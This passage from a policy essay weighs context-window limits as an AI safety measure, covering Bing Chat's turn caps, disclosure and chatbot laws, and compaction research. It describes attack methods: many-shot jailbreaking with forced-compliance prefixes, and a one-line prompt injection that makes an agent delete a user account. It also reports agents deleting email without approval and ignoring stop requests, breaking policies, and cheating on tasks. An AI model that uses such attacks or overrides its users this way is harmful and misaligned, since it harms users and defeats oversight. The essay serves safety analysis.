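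A context limit alone would not make a system bounded in this sense. An agent with a 4,000-token window and access to a bank's payment system could do far more damage than a model with a million-token window that only summarises novels. The essay also points out that a model can gain or lose capabilities when developers build it into a larger system, so a regulator would have to examine the whole system.

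Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* comes closer to a limit on length. He suggests building controls into AI chips so that an authority could license a fixed amount of training or use, measured in time, arithmetic operations or possibly tokens. This would limit total use rather than the length of any one input, but a token budget could still discourage long conversations. Because chat software resends the whole conversation at every turn, the budget for one conversation of 100 short turns would cover about 90 conversations of ten turns. The difference would be smaller if tokens that the provider had already processed and cached didn't count toward the budget.

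### What would the limit count?

Tokens are an awkward unit for a law because each developer chooses its own way of splitting text. A limit of 100,000 tokens could allow 3,000 lines of code by Google's estimate or 10,000 by Magic's. A developer could also fit more text under the limit by adding longer words and phrases to the model's vocabulary.

A limit in characters or bytes would be harder to evade in this way, but it would not work for images. An uncompressed colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is three million bytes, about as much as 750,000 tokens of English text, but Anthropic estimates that an image uses only about 2,000 tokens. A workable rule would probably need a separate maximum for each type of input.

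The rule would also have to cover everything in the window. A cap on the user's message alone would do little to limit an agent, which fills most of its window with tool results and its own reasoning. And a cap on each request would not limit a task that continues across many requests using summaries or saved notes.

### A limit in the model

Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so developers add a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Some older models look up each position in a table. If the table has 1,024 entries, it has none for token 1,025, and the software can't process that token without a change to the model.

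Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which treats the numbers that represent a token as pairs of coordinates. It rotates each pair by an angle *m*θ, where *m* is the token's position and θ is a fixed value for that pair. When the model compares tokens at positions *m* and *n*, the result depends on the difference between their angles, (*m* − *n*)θ, and therefore on how far apart they are.

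This formula works for any position, so it sets no hard limit. But a model trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens has never compared tokens further apart than that. Longer inputs produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output usually gets worse.

The developer controls this kind of limit through the encoding it chooses and the length of its training texts. An inspector with access to the model's files can read the encoding and the stated maximum length. The training records would show how long the texts were. The inspector would have to bypass the stated maximum and test the model on longer inputs to learn what it can do.

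A developer can later extend the window without training a new model. One method divides every position by a constant. To extend a window from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, the software divides by eight, so position 32,000 becomes 4,000, which is within the range used in training. Neighbouring tokens are then an eighth of a step apart, and the model may need some further training on long texts to adjust, but far less than its original training.

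Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do the same. They also run their own server, so they can change the stated maximum or delete the software that enforces it. A licence could forbid this, but the developer could not see what people do on private machines or recall the copies. A regulator therefore can't rely on a context limit in a model whose weights are downloadable or have been stolen.

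Some users still don't have enough memory to process long inputs, but smaller models and more efficient designs need much less, so this obstacle is shrinking. Aguirre's metered chips could in principle restrict use on private machines too, but only if manufacturers built the meters in and owners could not disable them.

### A limit on the server

If the weights stay on a company's own machines, its server software can count the tokens in each request and reject any that exceed the limit. Companies already do this for commercial reasons. The company can also change the limit by editing a setting, without retraining the model.

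An outside inspector can check such a limit cheaply if the server returns an error when an input is too long. The inspector starts with an input half as long as the largest possible one, then tries a longer one if the server accepts it or a shorter one if it returns an error. Each request halves the remaining range, so 20 requests can find any limit up to about a million tokens exactly. At Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2, this would cost at most about $160. Showing by random testing that the same model fails on fewer than one in a million inputs of that length would cost $24 million.

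The 20 requests show the limit for only one account on one day. The company might allow other customers or its own researchers to send longer inputs. To check the limit for everyone, an inspector would need a record of the length of every request and some assurance that the record was complete. The record would not need to include the text, so it would reveal much less about users than a full log of their conversations.

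Checking from outside is harder when the software removes text without returning an error. Simons quotes a Gemini user who said the chat could take in a massive file at first, but that its working memory then dropped to about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Other users said AI Studio, another Google service, gave them the full window. When a chatbot forgets something, the user can't tell whether the software removed the text or the model failed to use it. An inspector could find out by examining the input that the company's software sends to the model.

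### A limit in the product

An app can also limit the number of turns or the time in each session. The company that runs the app controls this limit, and may not be the company that developed the model. Anyone with an account can check the limit by counting turns or timing a session. The company can change it with an ordinary software update, and users can often get around it by starting a new session or using another app built on the same model.

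A limit on turns doesn't necessarily limit tokens. Five messages of 200,000 tokens each would fill a million-token window. An agent can also make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Limiting turns therefore works better for ordinary chat than for agents or long documents.

### Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat

The best-known limit of this kind dates from February 2023, when Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with selected users in more than 169 countries. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its "designed tone".

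Microsoft gave two explanations. Very long sessions, some of which had lasted two hours, could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. The company said the second problem took a lot of prompting to produce and most people would not encounter it.

On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, the app prompted the user to start a new topic, and the earlier conversation had to be cleared from the model's context.

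The company also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each turn counts as two messages, those conversations had at least 25 turns, five times the limit, so the 1% excludes shorter conversations that also went over it. Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations that went beyond five turns, so the number of people the limit affected is unknown.

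Users soon asked for longer chats. The following week, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* announced higher limits of six turns per session and 60 per day. The company said it had introduced the cap in response to "a handful of cases" involving long and intricate sessions that internal testing would not typically find. It also promised to stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily limit. Soon afterwards, Microsoft added a turn counter below each reply to show users when a session was about to end.

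The limits kept rising over the next few months. The March figures below come from Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) gives the date of the June increase.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
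|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The session limit rose sixfold in less than four months, to twice the length at which Microsoft first noticed problems. The June increase also applied to old conversations, so users who had reached an earlier limit could continue where they had stopped, according to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*.

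Microsoft was able to impose the cap within days because it only had to change the app. It could relax the cap just as easily, and had a commercial reason to do so. The company said it was also improving the model during this period, which may have made longer sessions safer. But its announcements included no rates of bad replies at any of these limits, so outsiders could not judge whether each increase was justified.

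### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to disclose the size of a model's context window but does not limit it. Other companies can build these models into many kinds of products. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what providers must tell those companies, including the format of inputs and outputs and "their maximum size (e.g. context window length, etc.)".

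The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that a separate list, Annex XI, covers the documentation providers prepare for the authorities. Providers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which includes a standard form for this information, the *Model Documentation Form*. Providers use it to report the maximum input size for text, images, audio and video separately, and write "N/A" if they have not defined one. A provider can therefore complete the form without setting any limit.

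An inspector could still compare the maximum stated in these disclosures with test results. But the disclosures describe the model's window, and someone using a chatbot built on that model might never learn how much of the conversation the model receives.

### Time rules for companion chatbots

Several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. Many of these laws require the chatbot to remind users at set intervals that they are talking to an AI. The table shows the intervals given in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

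| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every 3 hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No 3-hour reminder | Every 3 hours |

Some of these laws are not yet in force. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, but Idaho's and Nebraska's take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

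The content of the reminders varies too. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, California and Oregon require reminders to minors to include a suggestion to take a break. Washington requires more frequent reminders to minors than those states do, but no suggestion of a break.

None of these reminders ends the session or removes anything from the model's window, so the user can dismiss the message and carry on. Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT would have produced about 100 reminders at three-hour intervals if the timer had run throughout and the law had covered that chatbot.

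Time is also a poor measure of context length. A user who completes one 500-token turn a minute adds 90,000 tokens in three hours, less than a tenth of a million-token window. Someone who attaches a large set of documents can fill that window with the first message.

At least one company has imposed a hard time limit on minors. In October 2025, Character.AI, which runs a popular companion chatbot service, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit those chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. This went much further than a reminder, but the company did it voluntarily.

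Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that Washington treats violations of its AI companion law as unfair or deceptive business practices, and that courts can triple the damages.

An inspector can test a reminder by keeping a chat open for three hours, but it is harder to find out whether minors receive it. California's rule applies only if the company knows the user is a minor, so a company that never asks may have no duty to remind anyone. Washington's also covers services directed at children. Oregon's applies whenever the company has reason to believe the user is a minor, which probably means it must act on signs of a user's age. An inspector would need to see what the company knew about its users to check whether it did so.

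## What would a context limit achieve, and what would it cost?

The best argument for a context limit is that it could make safety training sufficient to stop many-shot jailbreaking. Training mainly raises the intercept, C, in the power law for these attacks, so an attacker needs more examples. If the context window can't hold that many, the attack fails, even though the model still learns from examples as fast as before.

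The table shows how the two measures combine, assuming an exponent of 0.5, a floor of zero and examples of 270 tokens each. A limit of 100,000 tokens allows about 370 examples, and a million-token window allows about 3,700.

| C | Probability of a bad answer, 100,000-token limit | Probability of a bad answer, million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 85% |
| 50 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 19% |

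When C is 10, the limit alone lowers the probability only from 85% to 59%. Raising C to 100 without a limit lowers it to 19%, and doing both lowers it to 0.6%. These values are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure its own model's curve before choosing a limit.

However, attackers can lower the intercept again by combining techniques. In one test, Anil and colleagues changed each example to demand that the reply begin with a phrase such as "Absolutely, here's", which made harmful answers more likely at every length they tried. In the table, a technique that cut C from 100 to 50 would raise the probability under the limit from 0.6% to 7%. A regulator would therefore have to leave a margin for the best combination of techniques, including ones nobody has published. Anil and colleagues also called limiting context length undesirable because it makes models less useful.

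A limit also fixes the longest input a developer has to test, so 10,000 full-length tests would cost $8,000 instead of $80,000 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. The developer could then train the model and its classifiers on every permitted length, which matters because defences often fail beyond the lengths used in training. In a conversation, a limit can interrupt drift by clearing older messages, as Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat did.

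### Failures that need only a short input

A 100,000-token window still allows about 10^500,000 inputs, so testing them all remains impossible. Some failures also occur with very little text. Anil and colleagues tested a string of characters that a computer search had chosen to make a model comply. The string greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when the input contained no examples, but had much less effect in longer inputs.

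*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a one-sentence attack. Text that an agent retrieved asked it to demonstrate the account-deletion feature, "as part of QA testing", by removing a particular user. The original model refused. A version trained further to resist prompt injection carried out such attacks 78% of the time, because the requests lacked the words it had learned to treat as suspicious.

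Newer systems resist short attacks better. Anthropic reports that an outside partner sent Claude Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, each in a single message, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. If defences against short attacks keep improving, long inputs will account for more of the remaining risk, which strengthens the case for a limit. But attacks spread over many requests will also account for more of it, and a limit on each request doesn't prevent them. Anthropic now stores business customers' traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks.

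### How work continues past the limit

A limit on each request restricts what a model can read at once, but software can carry information from one request to the next. The main methods are compaction, memory files, retrieval and dividing the work.

In compaction, when the agent's record nears the limit, typically at 90% to 95% of the window, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far. It then discards the record and starts a new input containing the summary and an instruction to continue. This can happen any number of times.

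Developers now train models to work this way. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, was OpenAI's first model trained to work across several windows by compaction, according to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*. In *CompactionRL* (2026), Li, Hou and colleagues trained an open model both to do tasks and to write the summaries. Its success rate on a standard set of programming problems rose by 6.6 percentage points to 66.4%. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 adopted the method. *RECAP* (2026) describes another training method that helped more when agents had only 16,000 tokens to work with. As such training improves, a given limit will restrict agents less.

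An agent with memory files writes notes to disk while it works and reads them back in a later request, so it doesn't need a summary of the whole record. When Anthropic's models played the card game Slay the Spire, memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved the older Opus 4.8's.

With retrieval, a collection of documents stays in storage. For each question, the software searches the collection and adds to the input only the passages that seem most relevant. The collection can be any size, but the model can miss whatever the search doesn't find.

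Dividing the work means giving parts of a job to separate sessions or agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and two billion input tokens. Each session began with no record of the earlier ones, so the agents kept progress files in a shared code repository. To claim a task, an agent added a text file naming it, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose another.

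The agents wrote 140 million tokens, or about 70,000 per session. A 100,000-token limit would probably have meant more and shorter sessions, but it would not necessarily have stopped the project.

### Ten million tokens through a 100,000-token window

Suppose a law firm has 10 million tokens of documents and wants a report on every dealing with one supplier. The model is limited to 100,000 tokens at a time, including its reply.

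1. The software stores the documents on disk and cuts them into 125 pieces of 80,000 tokens.
2. It sends the model one piece at a time, with 5,000 tokens of instructions. This leaves 15,000 tokens for reasoning and the reply.
3. The model writes a note of up to 500 tokens on each piece, and the software saves it.
4. The software sends all 125 notes, at most 62,500 tokens, with the same instructions, and the model writes the report.

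The job takes 126 requests and about 10.7 million input tokens, only 7% more than the documents contain. At Fable 5.2's price, the input costs about $86. For 100 million tokens of documents, there would be 1,250 notes, too many for one request, so the software would need about eight more requests to condense them first.

A limit matters more when the answer depends on comparing every part of the documents with every other part. To put each pair of passages in the same window, the software could cut the documents into 250 pieces of 40,000 tokens and send every possible pair. That takes 31,125 requests and 2.6 billion tokens, and costs about $21,000. With a million-token window and larger pieces, the same comparison takes 253 requests and costs about $1,800. A tighter limit makes this work much more expensive, but still possible.

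Real systems already handle inputs of this size. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the input outside the model and told the model only how long it was, how it began and how to access it. The model wrote code that cut the text into pieces and called another model on as many as it needed. They used GPT-5, with its window of 272,000 tokens, to answer 150 questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 alone scored zero because the text didn't fit in its window. A compaction agent scored 70.5%, and the recursive system scored 91.3% at an average cost of $0.99 per question.

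On a task that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries, GPT-5 and the compaction agent both scored 0.1 out of 100. The recursive system scored 58, or 76 when Zhang and colleagues allowed more levels of recursion. The inputs were only 32,000 tokens long and fitted easily into GPT-5's window, yet the model did much better when it worked through them in pieces. The compaction agent used a much smaller model to write its summaries, which may have lowered its scores.

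### What a small window can compute

Theory also suggests that a window limit does not restrict what a system can compute, provided the system can store text elsewhere. The standard theoretical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any computer can.

On its own, a model that reads a bounded amount of text and always gives the same reply to the same input is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that held the tape, the current position on it and the next instruction. In each cycle, software fetched the instruction, inserted the symbol at the current position and sent the result to the model. The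 model replied with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next instruction, and the software saved all three.

The universal machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, so there are at most 30 situations in which the model has to reply correctly. It did so with no change to its weights. The surrounding software only matched and replaced pieces of text, so it could not have done the computing itself.

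Some ways of continuing work are less powerful. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, analyse software that replaces old text with a summary and stores nothing else. The system's memory then stays the same size however long the input is, so it can't, for example, check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical. If the software instead keeps a queue of text, removing one token from the front as it adds one to the end, memory grows in proportion to the original input. The system matches a universal machine only if it has memory it can freely read and write, or if its output can make the queue grow. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes a growing queue of this kind in which each step depends on only two symbols.

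Cui and colleagues also point out that Schuurmans tested one real model and did not prove how a transformer would carry out the steps. These results also don't show whether such systems would be fast or reliable. Schuurmans's system calls the model for every step of the Turing machine, so even simple arithmetic would be very slow.

A context limit restricts what a model with no outside storage can compute. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a window of a given length gives a model the same computing power as a memory of that size, as long as the window can hold the whole input. But a window of 100,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold about 1.7 million bits, or 200 kilobytes, which is enough memory to run many useful programs, and harmful ones too.

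### How much usefulness a limit would cost

How much a context limit hurts performance depends on where an agent keeps its progress. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks, such as replicating research papers and rebuilding software, and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, and both could recover what they needed by rereading their files. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 on replicating papers with compaction at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The study covered only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs of each configuration.

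Compaction does more damage when the agent can't recover lost information. For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted one successful run of each task, had a model compress the record to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the compressed version. The agent then finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5.

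Interruptions did the most damage on office-style tasks involving files and tools. Agents finished about 32% of these, compared with 43% of web research tasks and 74% of programming tasks. Later interruptions were worse for web research, where agents finished 52.9% of tasks when interrupted a quarter of the way through, but only 34.6% when interrupted three-quarters of the way through. For programming tasks, the rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because by then much of the work was already in the code. The agents could take only as many further actions as the original run had left, so they had little chance to recover anything the summary omitted. That probably explains much of the difference from Salle and colleagues' results.

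A limit would also restrict learning from examples, which is harder to split across several windows because the examples need to be in one window together. Harmless tasks follow the same kind of power law as attacks. With an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, cutting the number of examples from 3,700 to 370 makes the negative log-likelihood of the right answer about three times as high. If a customer's task and an attack have the same exponent, a limit slows both equally.

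Some of the most valuable tasks are also very long. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 spent more than a week on a largely autonomous genomics project. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model that outperformed one 100 times larger, recently published in *Science*. A week of work probably wouldn't fit into a million-token window either, so projects like this already depend on saved files and notes. A lower limit would make them slower and less reliable, though nobody has measured by how much.

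### How a limit can reduce safety

A shorter window means more frequent compaction, and summaries often leave out the rules an agent is supposed to follow. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but not to act until she told it to. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost this instruction. It began deleting her email and ignored repeated messages to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she had to run to the computer to stop it, and that the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

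Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted email without approval before its context was compacted at 100,000 tokens. After compaction, it did so in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the user's rule. Repeating the rule in the next message reduced the number to 13.

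Summaries are more likely to omit restrictions than goals. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions and found that summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. In their software-rebuilding task, the first summary omitted about one of three rules against cheating, and the tenth omitted about two, although the model had been explicitly told to preserve constraints. The cheating had started before the first summary, so the omissions did not cause it.

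A lower limit helps each compaction keep more of the users' rules, but it also makes compactions more frequent. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token records kept up to about 90% of users' rules, while summaries of 100,000-token records kept about 17% on average. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule has only a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions.

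Keeping the rules separate from the summary largely solves this problem. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts the rules from the conversation and adds them after each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents never broke a policy while they could see it, but broke it 30% of the time after one compaction. Pinning the policy in the context brought the rate back to zero. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), the loss-of-control rate was zero when the summary kept the constraints and 87% when it omitted them. A law that limited context length would therefore also need to require developers to preserve an agent's constraints word for word.

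A shorter history can also make danger harder to detect. A user's distress may be clear only from many messages together, which is why OpenAI gives ChatGPT safety summaries of earlier chats. A harmful request scattered through a long file would be even harder to recognise if the software sent each fragment to the model separately. A regulator could reduce this problem by exempting monitoring systems from the limit, so that a separate classifier could still read the whole history.

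### Limits on tokens, memory and actions

A regulator could instead limit the total tokens a task uses, the information an agent stores, or the actions it may take. The table compares these options with a limit on each request, using three of the cases above.

| What the limit covers | Many-shot attack in one input | The law firm's 10-million-token job | Deleting email without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
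| Tokens per request | Fewer examples fit | Makes it slightly more expensive | No protection, and more compaction |
| Tokens per task | Helps only if the budget is very small | Stops it if the budget is below 10.7 million | Little effect |
| Stored memory | No effect | Restricts the documents and notes | Little effect |
| Tools and actions | No effect on a text answer | Restricts which files it can read | Blocks the deletion |

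A token budget for a whole task is harder to avoid by splitting up the work, because every request counts towards it. A budget of 20 million tokens would allow the law firm's report but not Carlini's compiler. But the rule would have to define a task, or a developer could split one large task into many small ones. Token use is also a poor measure of harm, since deleting an inbox takes far fewer tokens than reading it. Chen and colleagues found that agents often repeated work after a poor summary until they used up their permitted actions, so a tight budget could stop useful work because compaction had gone badly.

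Limiting stored memory is better justified in theory, because a system with a fixed window and fixed storage has a fixed number of states. It would also restrict agents more than a window limit does. Chen and colleagues interrupted programming tasks three-quarters of the way through. An agent with no record or summary of the earlier work finished 71.9% of them when it had the saved files, but only 15.6% when it had to start again. The files are often the product itself, though. Carlini's compiler has 100,000 lines of code, which would be between one and three million tokens by the usual estimates, so a storage limit that allowed it would also allow notes many times longer than a 100,000-token window.

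Limiting actions addresses some harms more directly. Li and Zhao argue for least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The model proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against what the user has authorised, then allows it, narrows it or asks a person. This check would have protected Yue's inbox even after the agent lost her instruction, because the separate program would not have depended on the model's context.

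The evidence that such checks are needed is clearer than the evidence of how well they work. Li and Zhao cite tests in which leading models, with no attacker involved, stayed within the access a task required in fewer than 15% of requests. One reason is that a tool with broad access is often easier to use, because it requires fewer details from the model than a tool limited to one folder.

Li and Zhao go further and argue that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the model's input doesn't show what the user has authorised. *Governance Decay* gives some reason to doubt this. After compaction, violations of an organisation's own policies rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of safety norms learned in training rose by only six. Training therefore seems to protect general norms fairly well, while rules specific to one user or company need outside enforcement.

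Permissions don't stop a model from writing dangerous instructions, because the harm is in the text itself. It is also hard to predict what an open-ended task will require, and Li and Zhao leave open how permissions should pass from an agent to the agents it starts. Carlini avoided these questions by turning off permission checks and running each agent in a container (an isolated environment on the computer) without internet access. One agent accidentally ended its own work by shutting down the program that kept it running.
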